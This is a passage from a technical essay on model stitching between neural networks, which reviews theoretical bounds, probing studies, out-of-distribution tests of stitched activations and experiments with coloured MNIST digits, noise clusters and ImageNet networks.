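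The conclusion does hold if the receiver's loss is zero, because a perfect stitch then leaves no uncertainty for the receiver's layer to remove. When there is some loss, a simple bound still applies:

$$I(Z_{\text{rec}};Y \mid Z_{\text{send}}) \le H(Y \mid Z_{\text{send}}) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{stitched}}.$$

The stitched model's loss, rather than its difference from the receiver's loss, limits how much information can be missing. For an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, little can be missing. Lenc and Vedaldi's AlexNet receiver was wrong on 43% of ImageNet images, so a good deal could be missing even if stitching added no loss.

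Trained heads are also not Bayes-optimal in general. If a head does not use all the information in the receiver's layer, a sender with less information can match the receiver's loss. A zero penalty then shows that the sender can supply as much information as this head extracts from the receiver's layer, which may be less than the layer contains.

### What the penalty measures when the stitch is affine

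Real stitches are not rich enough to approximate any function, so Almudévar and Ortega prove a second result for restricted ones. Let $h$ be the receiver's head and $\mathcal{S}$ the permitted stitches. They take as the predictive family the head itself, reading $Z_{\text{rec}}$, together with every combination $h \circ s$, reading $Z_{\text{send}}$. Conditional usable information is the reduction in loss from adding one variable to another, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z_{\text{send}}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z_{\text{send}}, Z_{\text{rec}})$. For this family it equals

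$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_{\text{rec}} \to Y \mid Z_{\text{send}}) = \max\Big(0,\; \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(h \circ s(Z_{\text{send}})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(h(Z_{\text{rec}})\big)\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the stitching penalty in cross-entropy, with negative values set to zero. This result does not require a Bayes-optimal head.

The proof is short because each predictor in the family reads only one of the two layers. With only the sender's activations, the lowest possible loss is that of the best stitched model. With both sets of activations, it is the lower of that loss and the receiver's. The difference between these two lowest losses is the penalty. Conditional usable information is weaker than Shannon conditional information because no predictor can combine the layers. In the two-bit example, the conditional usable information is zero and the Shannon conditional information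 is one bit.

So the proposition establishes what the penalty measures but adds no evidence about the layers beyond the penalty itself. "Usable" here means usable by one head, through one family of stitches, on one task. A zero penalty with an affine stitch supports this form of step 1: the sender's layer has enough information for the receiver's head to match its usual loss, in a format that an affine map can convert. The untrained-sender control fits this reading, since random deep layers may well have the information but not in that format.

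A linear stitch just before the receiver's final linear layer gives no information about the receiver. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco prove this for squared-error loss in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*. They show that the best stitched model has the same error as the best linear readout trained directly on the sender's layer. This is because a linear stitch followed by a linear layer is itself a linear readout, and if the final layer has full rank, some stitch can produce any linear readout of the sender.

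### Fine and coarse tasks

Whether two layers count as functionally similar depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a fine task implies similarity on any coarser task, one whose label is a function of the fine label. If the receiver's layer adds no information about an animal's breed beyond what the sender's layer provides, it also adds none about whether the animal is a dog.

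For Shannon information, this is correct as it stands. The version for restricted stitches also requires a predictive family that allows the head's outputs to be regrouped, so that the probabilities of all the breeds can be summed into "dog", and its proof again assumes a Bayes-optimal head. The proof also relies on equal loss on the fine task implying equal loss on the coarse one, which does not hold in general. Suppose the coarse task in the two-bit example is to report the second bit. The intact receiver is always right and the stitched model is at chance, although they have the same loss on the four-class task. As before, the problem disappears if the loss on the fine task is zero.

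Similarity on a coarse task does not imply similarity on a finer one. Comparing the counting network from the parity example with a network whose layer at the cut holds only the parity shows why. The counting network's layer holds the one-hot count, and its head adds the values at the positions for 1 and 3 and answers "odd" if the sum is above one half.

Stitching from the count to the parity is easy, since the parity is the sum of two positions. In the other direction, the earlier stitch for a sender that copies the parity forward also works. It can, for instance, turn even parity into a count of 0 and odd parity into a count of 1. Stitching gives 100% accuracy both ways, so the two layers are functionally similar in the strictest sense for the task of computing parity.

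They are still quite different layers. With uniform random bits, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The total variance of a one-hot vector is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives

$$1 - \frac{1 + 9 + 9 + 1}{64} = \frac{11}{16}.$$

If the parity is even, the count is 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4. If it is odd, the count is 1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. The variance that remains once the parity is known is therefore

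$$1 - \frac{1 + 9}{16} = \frac{6}{16},$$

so the parity explains 5/16 out of 11/16, or 5/11 of the variance of the count.

If we keep both layers but change the counting network's head to report whether at least two of the bits are 1, the stitched model's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The count still determines the answer, but the parity leaves out part of the count that the new task needs. The best guess from the parity is "yes" if it is even and "no" if it is odd, which is right on six of the eight inputs.

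Almudévar and Ortega tested the relation between fine and coarse tasks on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They kept the trained layers fixed and trained a new linear head for the 20 groups. They scored each pair of layers by dividing the stitched model's accuracy by the intact receiver's. Many pairs stitched much better in one direction than the other, so they used the lower of the two scores. The score on the 20 groups was almost always at least as high as the score on the 100 classes.

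This pattern goes beyond the theorem, which covers only perfect stitches, and makes it more plausible that coarse tasks are easy to pass. The few exceptions were pairs that scored high on both tasks. Almudévar and Ortega attribute these exceptions to noise in training the stitches, but the theorem does not rule out real exceptions where the classifiers make errors.

### Functional similarity without representational similarity

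The most fine-grained task possible is to reconstruct the input. Almudévar and Ortega use this task to define two layers as representationally similar if neither has information about the input that the other lacks. Every deterministic label is a function of the input, so representationally similar layers are also functionally similar on every task with deterministic labels. For restricted predictors, the proof requires exact maps between the layers in both directions, drawn from a family that contains all compositions of its members. Affine maps between layers meet the composition requirement.

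One measure is to fit a map from each layer to the other by least squares and take the lower of the two fractions of variance explained. This is also a form of usable information, since Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information is the variance explained, up to a constant. The count and the parity score 5/11, or about 0.45, on this measure, although they stitch perfectly.

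High functional similarity with low representational similarity is common in trained networks. Almudévar and Ortega compared 58 trained models from 14 architectures on six image datasets, which gave 12,459 pairs of layers. They counted a pair as highly functionally similar if the stitched model kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, nearly all pairs met this standard, as the theory predicts, but many pairs with low representational similarity also met it. All the models were supervised image classifiers, and each stitch joined two convolutional networks or two fully connected ones, so the result may not extend to transformers or language models.

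*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several standard similarity measures capture how closely linear decoders trained on two layers agree, averaged over a wide range of targets. Stitching tests only one target, so two layers can stitch well but score low on these measures.

Insulla and colleagues put the relation between the two kinds of similarity into a formula. Their bound is for squared-error loss and a linear stitch, and it assumes that the receiver's head is Lipschitz with constant $\kappa$, meaning that its output never changes by more than $\kappa$ times the change in its input. Let $R$ be the receiver's own error and $\tilde{A}$ the squared error that remains after the best linear prediction of the receiver's activations from the sender's. Then

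$$R_{\text{stitched}} \le R + \kappa^2 \tilde{A} + 2\kappa\sqrt{\tilde{A} R} = \big(\sqrt{R} + \kappa\sqrt{\tilde{A}}\big)^2.$$

The argument is that a stitch fitted by directly matching the receiver's activations has an average error of $\tilde{A}$, the head can magnify that error by at most $\kappa^2$, and the best stitch for the task does no worse. Insulla and colleagues describe this as a bound by kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, but the quantity in the formula is a close relative that weights directions by their variance in the receiver only. They also extend the bound to other families of stitches, with $\tilde{A}$ as the error of the best match in the family.

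The bound guarantees a good stitch when alignment is high, but the paper notes that the converse need not hold. For parity stitched into the counting network, $R$ is 0, $\tilde{A}$ is 3/8 and $\kappa$ is $\sqrt{2}$, since the head adds two positions. The bound allows a squared error of 3/4, three times the error of always answering one half. The actual error is zero, so we can infer little about $\tilde{A}$ from a low penalty.

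### Information that is present and information that the sender uses

Even when the sender's layer has the right information in a convenient format, the sender may not use it. Researchers who study language models have long faced this problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's frozen activations. A stitched model is much like a probe whose later layers are fixed in advance.

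A probe's accuracy may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from what the representation encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag and training probes to predict the tags from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can only succeed by memorising which tag goes with which word. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech but only 71.2% on random tags.

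Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and prefer probes with more of it. Their results support using simple stitches, but the linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on the control task shows that simple maps can also memorise a lot. A control task keeps the trained sender's representation and replaces the task, so it could catch memorisation that depends on features only a trained sender has. The untrained-sender control could miss this, because it keeps the task and replaces the representation.

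Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether information is used by removing it from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the last layer's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common value. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, word prediction was 94% accurate.

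| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing them does not hurt BERT's predictions of words it can see. Across the properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result concerns only what BERT computes after the removal. The result is also less clear when BERT has to predict a word it cannot see, because removing phrase boundaries then lowered accuracy by about one point,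 somewhat more than removing random directions did.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later found that in two of three cases the removal method damaged word prediction less than random removal did, and that two newer methods avoided this problem. The exact figures for BERT are therefore uncertain, but researchers using other methods have also found information that a network carries without using. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

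A network's activations can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials where a language model picked the wrong candidate and found that a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time. A receiver that could decode the answer as the probe does would outperform the sender on those trials.

The same can happen when we stitch two networks that do the same task. Suppose the sender is the parity network that keeps a running exclusive-or, with $u = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_3$ at its middle layer. No affine stitch can pass the parity from there to the counting network's head, because the combined model would be an affine threshold on $u$ and $x_3$, which gets at most six of the eight inputs right. Now suppose we add four units to the sender's middle layer that hold the one-hot count, and give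 them zero weight in its late layers. The sender's answers do not change, but a stitch can now copy the count across and reach 100% accuracy.

Deleting the four units separates the two kinds of information. The stitched model's accuracy drops back to 75%, while the sender still computes parity perfectly from $u$ and $x_3$. Researchers could run the same check on trained networks by removing from the sender's layer whatever the stitched model relies on, then measuring the sender's own accuracy.

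## Whether the stitch recreates the receiver's normal internal states

Stitches between layers at different depths gave the first strong reason to doubt step 2 of the inference, the claim that the stitch recreates the receiver's usual internal state.

### Late layers that stitch into early ones

Bansal and colleagues compared layers at matching depths. Hernandez and colleagues trained stitches from every residual block (a small group of convolutional layers that adds its output to its input) in the sender into every residual block in the receiver. They did this for all pairs of their 16 small ResNets, each of which classified CIFAR-10 with over 90% accuracy. They expected each sender block to match one receiver block, or at most a few neighbouring ones. On the usual view, every layer discards some detail about the image, and a stitch cannot restore it.

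Stitching a sender block into a receiver block gave high accuracy whenever the receiver block was at the same or an earlier relative depth, meaning $j/J \le i/I$ for block $i$ of a sender with $I$ blocks and block $j$ of a receiver with $J$ blocks. Stitches from early blocks into late ones had low accuracy. The same pattern appeared between a ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, whichever was the sender.

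If high accuracy meant that the stitch had recreated the receiver's normal activations, a network's last block would have to retain nearly all the information about the image that its first block contains. Hernandez and colleagues consider this possible, though it contradicts the usual view. They also point out that the stitch may only need to pass on the class. Their "hacking hypothesis" is that the stitch produces activations unlike those the receiver normally gets, but which still lead to the right answer. These might resemble an average member of the class, or an adversarial example, which is an input engineered to produce a chosen output.

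To test the hypothesis, they trained a second set of stitches to minimise the squared distance to the receiver's own activations, and used the distance these reached as a baseline. They predicted that the ordinary stitches, trained on the task, would be many orders of magnitude further away. In one of the four sets of figures they tabulate for all pairs of blocks, the mean squared distance was about a thousand times larger for the ordinary stitches, but in the other three it was only 1.7 to 2.8 times larger. They concluded, fairly, that the test did not settle the matter.

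### Stitches within a single network

Balogh and Jelasity stitched networks to themselves to get cases where the right answer is known in advance. A stitch from a layer into the same layer should match perfectly. A stitch from block 8, the last block in their ResNets, into block 1 sends the output through the network again, and a stitch from block 1 into block 8 skips everything in between. They used ten ResNet-18s, with eight residual blocks each and an average accuracy of 93.6%, and ten small vision transformers, with twelve encoder blocks each and an average accuracy of 88.9%. All of them classify CIFAR-10 images. Each stitch started from the direct-matching solution for 100 images and then trained on the task loss for 30 passes through the data. The score was relative accuracy, which is the stitched model's accuracy divided by the intact network's.

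In the ResNets, stitching block 8 into any other block, including block 1, gave a relative accuracy of 1.00. By this score, block 8 is as similar to block 1 as block 1 is to itself. Stitching block 1 into block 8 gave a relative accuracy of 0.40.

Balogh and Jelasity then counted how often each measure picks out the right layer as the most similar one. Within a network, the right layer is the layer itself. Between two networks that differ only in their seed, it is the layer at the same depth. They compared stitching with several statistics that need no stitch, including linear CKA. Let the rows of $A$ and $B$ hold two layers' activations on the same inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. Then

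$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F \, \|B^{\top}B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator goes through all pairs of inputs, multiplies the pair's similarity in one layer by its similarity in the other, and adds up the products. The denominator scales the result so that it cannot exceed 1.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
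|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Picking a layer at random | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss stitching ranks a transformer layer as most similar to itself in only 29 of 120 cases. This is partly because many stitches reach a relative accuracy near 1.00, so differences of a fraction of a per cent decide which layer ranks first. Direct matching judged by distance can hardly fail this test within a network, because the identity map reproduces a layer exactly. The comparison between networks is fairer. Task-loss stitching does poorly there too, but so do two older statistics. A weighted form of canonical correlation analysis scores exactly at chance for both architectures,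 and a distance based on the best rotation scores below 20%.

### Activations that the receiver does not normally have

Choosing the wrong layer does not show what the stitch is doing. For that, Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the stitched activations are out of distribution, meaning that they differ recognisably from those the receiver has on ordinary images. They trained a separate detector network for each layer. The detector first learns to classify images from the receiver's normal activations at that layer. It then learns to give those activations low energy, and to give high energy to the activations that the receiver has on 300,000 unrelated images. The energy of an activation $a$ is

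$$E(a) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(a)},$$

where $z_k$ is the detector's raw score for class $k$. It is low when the detector strongly recognises some class.

They summarise the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. At 0.5 the detector cannot tell the two sets apart, and at 1 it separates them completely. These are the results for stitches into the first and last blocks of a ResNet:

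| Sender block | Into block 1: relative accuracy | Into block 1: AUROC | Into block 8: relative accuracy | Into block 8: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

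All eight stitches into block 1 work almost perfectly, but only those from blocks 1 and 2 produce activations that look normal. So accuracy does not show whether step 2 holds.

Even a stitch from a layer into itself can produce activations that differ from the normal ones. The stitch from block 6 into block 6 has an AUROC of 0.89, although training started from the identity map, which reproduces the normal activations exactly. Stitches into block 7 deviate in the opposite direction. The AUROC is 0.29 from block 7 itself and 0.10 from block 8, so the stitched activations usually have lower energy than the real ones. An AUROC of 0.10 separates the two sets as well as 0.90 does. These stitches seem to produce activations that fit their class better than those of actual photographs. In the vision transformers, stitches between layers at the same depth were often out of distribution as well.

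Balogh and Jelasity checked whether resizing the grid caused the out-of-distribution activations. The grids in a ResNet shrink with depth, and the jump in the table between blocks 2 and 3 coincides with the first change of size. In a modified ResNet whose grids all have the same size, distant layers still stitched well, and the activations were still out of distribution.

However, the detector compares two collections of activations, whereas step 2 is about each input separately. A stitch would pass even if it gave the receiver its normal activations for a different photograph of a cat. An AUROC close to 0.5 is therefore only weak evidence for step 2, although one far from 0.5 is evidence against it.

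Csiszárik and colleagues had earlier measured the match directly. They started from the direct-matching solution at the third layer of their ten-layer network and trained it further on the task. As the loss fell, the stitch explained less of the variance in the receiver's activations, and CKA tended to fall too. Some loss of fit was inevitable, since training started from the best possible fit. They also stitched a ResNet to itself, starting from the identity map, and added a penalty on CKA to the task loss. Accuracy hardly changed, but CKA dropped below 0.7, lower than the average of about 0.92 for ordinary stitches between different ResNets. A stitch can therefore preserve accuracy without closely reproducing the receiver's normal activations, even when a network is stitched to itself.

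### How an affine map can do this

Balogh and Jelasity remark that it would be somewhat surprising if so weak a map could produce activations that fool the receiver. But classifiers tend to group their late activations by class, and that makes the job easy. Suppose that the sender's activations for class $k$ all lie within a distance $\delta$ of a centre $c_k$. With ten classes and hundreds of channels, the ten centres will normally be affinely independent, which means that none of them lies in the flat space through the others. Then for any ten targets $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ there is an affine map $s(a) = Wa + b$ with

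$$s(c_k) = t_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

This map puts every activation of class $k$ within $\|W\|\delta$ of $t_k$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If the receiver's late layers assign class $k$ to every point within that distance of $t_k$, the stitched model is always right. But $t_k$ need not be an activation that the receiver produces on images of class $k$, or on any image. This also makes it less surprising that Smith and colleagues could stitch even clustered random noise into trained classifiers.

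In a convolutional network, the stitch has less freedom because it applies the same map at every position, so a faithful copy is even less likely. In these ResNets, block 8 produces a 4 × 4 grid and block 1 a 32 × 32 grid with 64 channels. A stitch from block 8 into block 1 interpolates the grid and mixes the channels, and the order of these two steps doesn't change the result. The stitch therefore stretches a 4 × 4 pattern of 64 channels, or 1,024 numbers, over a space where the receiver normally has 65,536. It cannot reproduce the edges and textures of a photograph, but the high accuracy shows that the remaining seven blocks still assign the right class to these blurred patterns.

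The counting network answers "odd" if its entries for 1 and 3 sum to more than one half. Stitching the parity into this network allows an exact comparison. The following three stitches are all affine and give the right answer on all eight inputs.

| Stitch | Output if even | Output if odd | Mean squared distance from the receiver's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | (¼, 0, ¾, 0) | (0, ¾, 0, ¼) | 0.375 |
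| Substitution | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Exaggeration | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 9.75 |

The substitution stitch always produces an activation that the receiver uses, but it is the wrong one on half of the inputs. The exaggeration stitch produces activations that never occur in the receiver. Direct matching gets closest, but its outputs are averages of the activations for several counts, and these never occur in the receiver either. No stitch could get closer, because the parity does not determine the count. A task loss based on accuracy cannot distinguish the three stitches, and one that rewards confidence may well favour exaggeration.

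### Direct matching as the remedy

Balogh and Jelasity recommend replacing task-loss stitching with direct matching. In their experiments, the activations looked normal when direct matching gave high accuracy, and accuracy was low when the activations were out of distribution. High accuracy with direct matching is therefore some evidence that the stitch recreates the receiver's normal internal states.

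They also tested whether direct matching follows differences in what a linear classifier can read from a layer. The first test simplified a layer's activations step by step and checked whether similarity fell with the classifier's accuracy. Another compared layers of different depths across seeds. Over two architectures and three image datasets, the accuracy version of direct matching had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 with the classifier's results. CKA's correlations in the first test ranged from 0.63 to 0.90. However, these tests favour measures that follow decodable information, so they bear more on step 1 than on step 2.

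Direct matching also has weaknesses. Between two transformers, the accuracy version identified the corresponding layer in 11.85% of cases and the distance version in 25.19%, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The two versions also give conflicting results. Distance is much better at finding the corresponding layer in CIFAR-10 ResNets, but in the comparison across seeds and depths for ImageNet ResNets, its correlation was not significant, while the accuracy version's was 0.96. In transformers trained on ImageNet, similarities were very low even between late layers of a single network. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that these small networks form brittle representations when the task is too hard for them.

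Some of direct matching's poor accuracy may come from its implementation. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) argue in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* that Balogh and Jelasity's version is at an unfair disadvantage because it uses few training images and does not update the running averages that the networks use to normalise their activations. They fit the same objective on the full training set.

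Csiszárik and colleagues also object that direct matching treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they affect the receiver's later layers. If some channels of the receiver's layer held noise that the later layers did not use, the distance would be large even though nothing important was missing. This is a sound objection to using distance as a score, but it is less clear that it explains low accuracy. An unrestricted least-squares fit already predicts each channel as well as an affine map can, so giving some channels more weight would not change the solution. Weighting matters when the stitch is limited to a low rank, because everything it passes on must fit into that many dimensions. At ranks 4, 8 and 16, they found that task-loss training clearly beat least squares. For unrestricted stitches, a likelier cause of low accuracy, which they also name, is that least squares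 does not account for the receiver's decision boundaries, where a small error can change the answer.

Researchers who edit a network's activations to find out how it works also have to ask whether a departure from the normal activations matters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), by Grant and colleagues, distinguishes harmless departures from "pernicious" ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes the harmless ones as lying in directions that the later computation ignores, and the pernicious ones as activating "hidden pathways", which produce the expected output through a mechanism that the network does not otherwise use. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $V$, for example, adding a vector $d$ with $Vd = 0$ is harmless. Grant and colleagues conclude that any departure outside such null spaces may be pernicious,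 and they have no general method for telling which ones are.

For stitching, this suggests a weaker form of step 2, close to Bansal and colleagues' formal statement: the stitch recreates the receiver's state in the respects that the later layers use. The detector's scores do not refute that version, because a harmless departure can also be easy to detect. One way to test it is to follow the activations further into the receiver. Athanasiadis and colleagues train the stitch to do this. Write $b_l(x)$ for the receiver's own activations at layer $l$ and $\tilde{b}_l(x)$ for those of the stitched model at the same layer. Their objective is

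$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l=m}^{L-1} C_l \, \frac{\|\tilde{b}_l(x) - b_l(x)\|}{\|b_l(x)\|},$$

where the weights $C_l$ are equal by default. The sum runs from the cut to the last layer before the output, and uses no labels.

This objective avoided some failures of task training. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained stitches on adversarially altered images. Task-loss stitches between two ordinary networks became less accurate on normal images and somewhat more accurate on altered ones, although neither network had learned to resist such alterations. Stitches trained with the new objective or by direct matching were much more stable.

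Distant layers still appeared similar under the new objective. Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that this similarity belongs to the networks' internal behaviour and is not an artefact of task training. If so, some of the late-into-early stitches would count as successes of the weaker kind. But the last layer in the sum is the one just before the output, where the receiver's activations are already grouped by class. A stitch can do well there by getting the class right, much as it can under the task loss. The result would be more convincing if the match also held in the layers just after the cut, before the receiver's activations are grouped by class. The group's later method, invariance-aware stitching, constrains the stitch further.

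### What survives for step 1

None of this undermines step 1. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines a perfect stitch without requiring the activations to match. Combining parts of networks, as *KLAS* does, doesn't require matching activations either. Balogh and Jelasity note that the success of such hybrids need not come from similar representations.

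The sender may still supply something different from what the receiver normally uses. At block 1, an intact ResNet has a detailed description of the image but no clear indication of its class, which the remaining blocks compute from that description. A stitch from block 8 gives those blocks a class that the sender has already computed, in a form that they pass through to the output. The receiver may then never compute the class from edges and textures as it usually does. A high score for such a stitch therefore supports the claim that block 8 contains the class, but does not show that block 8 contains the information from which the receiver normally computes the class.

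## Stitches between networks that rely on different input cues

Step 3 of the inference is that two networks rely on the same input cues if one stitches into the other. Testing this requires networks whose cues are known in advance. In the workshop paper *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Smith and Marcu (2024) argued from experiments on such networks that two networks can reach the same conclusion while representing very different information. Smith and colleagues then ran a larger set of experiments, some of which test step 3 much more directly than others.

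### Networks trained on coloured digits

Smith and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave the images backgrounds in ten colours. They made four versions.

| Dataset | What the image shows | Label | Cue that predicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | A white digit on the colour assigned to that digit | The digit | Shape or colour |
| Digit | A white digit on a random colour | The digit | Shape |
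| Colour | A white digit on a random colour | The colour | Colour |
| Colour-Only | A plain colour with no digit | The colour | Colour |

The shade varied by about 10% from image to image, so a network could not memorise ten colour values. A network trained on the Digit set can't use the background to classify, and one trained on the Colour set can't use the shape. If each did its own task perfectly, the two networks would give the same answer on about one in ten images with random backgrounds.

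The first experiment uses the usual setting. The receiver is a ResNet-18 trained on the Digit set, and the stitch is trained and tested on Correlated images, where colour and shape each give the right answer. Smith and colleagues cut the networks at five places, before each of the four groups of residual blocks and before the final linear classifier. The intact receiver scored 97.8% on the Correlated test images. With the Colour network as sender, the stitched model scored 99.9% at the first cut and was more accurate than the intact receiver at all five, so the penalty was always negative. Because the sender relies on colour and the receiver on shape, this result is a counterexample to step 3.

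The result does not depend on large weights in the stitch. When Smith and colleagues added a penalty on weight size to the training loss, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or more at every cut under the mildest penalty. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, but they also impaired stitches from a network into itself. Most senders stitched well in VGG19, an older architecture without skip connections. In a much smaller convolutional network, a colour sender reached about 77% at the two earlier cuts and over 97% at the two later ones, compared with 88.2% for the intact receiver.

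One possible explanation is that the Colour network still carries the digit's shape, at least in its early layers. The first cut comes after a single convolution and a pooling step, which are very unlikely to have erased the outline of a digit. The stitch might then be passing shape to the receiver in roughly the usual way. That would support the weaker claim that both layers contain the cue the receiver needs, but not step 3, because the Colour network's own answers do not depend on the shape.

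The network trained on Colour-Only images complicates this explanation. Its training images contained no digits, and on its own it scored only 68.6% on Correlated images. (Smith and colleagues write that all their networks exceed 98% on this test, but their results table shows otherwise.) When it was stitched into the Digit receiver at the first cut, the hybrid scored 99.9%, better than either original network. The stitch must therefore have used something in the sender's early activations that the sender's later layers do not use.

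The untrained-sender control raises a more serious objection. In the coloured-digit experiment, stitching an untrained ResNet-18 into the Digit receiver also gave better accuracy than the intact receiver, though slightly worse than stitching in the trained colour networks. In VGG19, an untrained sender even beat the Digit network stitched to itself. Untrained senders do well here because random layers preserve colour very well. Linear classifiers that Smith and colleagues trained on the activations of untrained ResNet-18s identified the colour of a plain patch with 100% accuracy at every depth. For greyscale digits, accuracy was 98% near the input and 83% at the last layer. Running the control would have shown that this task is too easy for a successful stitch to be much evidence about the sender.

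Smith and colleagues reply that the untrained senders strengthen their case by showing how little a sender needs. They are right, but the control still weakens the example as a warning to careful users of the method. It does not make step 3 valid, because an untrained sender can show whether a cue is easy to read from random features, but not whether two trained networks use the same cue.

The objection is weaker for a harder task. Image classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to rely on texture. Stylized ImageNet alters the same photographs so that local texture no longer predicts the class, and networks trained on it have to rely more on shape. Smith and colleagues stitched an ordinary ResNet-50 into one trained on the stylised images and tested the result on ordinary photographs. The receiver alone scored 60.2% on these. From the first cut to the last, the stitched models scored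 58.4%, 58.6%, 61.5%, 65.3%, 70.4% and 74.3%, so they beat the receiver from the third cut onwards. An untrained sender could hardly distinguish a thousand classes this well at the deeper cuts.

Here, however, the difference in cues is only one of degree. A network that leans on texture still registers shape, and nobody knows exactly what either network uses. Smith and colleagues themselves rest their claims on the coloured digits and offer the larger cases as supporting evidence. (The stitch in the opposite direction failed.)

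### Stitches trained on a task the receiver never had

To rule out leaked shape information, Smith and colleagues trained and tested a stitch on plain patches of colour, with no digits. The sender was a Colour-Only network, and the receiver had learned to classify greyscale MNIST digits. The stitched model scored 100% at every cut, while the intact receiver scored 99.0% on greyscale digits.

They then repeated the test without a sender network. For each of ten classes, they drew a random vector with the dimensions of the receiver's layer and made 6,000 training examples by adding small random offsets to it. These clusters of noise depict nothing, but they also stitched successfully into the Digit receiver.

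In a third experiment, the sender and the receiver were the same network. Smith and colleagues cut it, placed a stitch between the halves and trained the stitch on the network's usual images with each label moved up by one, so that the correct answer for a 7 was 8. The greyscale network fell short of its normal accuracy at the early cuts but matched it at the later ones. Networks trained on the Correlated and Colour-Only sets could also learn the shifted labels. A network that distinguishes 7s from 8s must represent them differently, yet when the first half processed a 7, the stitch gave the second half a state that it classifies as 8. The labels used to train the stitch determined which sender class it matched to which receiver class.

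Such a pairing can be made without class labels. Smith and colleagues also stitched autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image to a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. They joined an encoder for pictures of clothing to a decoder for digits. In one variant, they paired the encodings of the two datasets without labels, by minimising the total distance between partners. The hybrid turned clothes into recognisable digits.

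Two larger experiments used ResNet-50s. In the first, Smith and colleagues stitched clusters of noise for 1,000 classes into an ImageNet classifier. In the second, the sender was an ImageNet network processing photographs from ten classes, and the receiver had learned to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, which are images of sound. The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its original task.

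| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Linear | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise into ImageNet | 4.77% | 4.11% | 96.59% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.13% |
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.40% | 19.00% | 25.00% | 46.20% | 75.60% | 88.40% | 77.98% |

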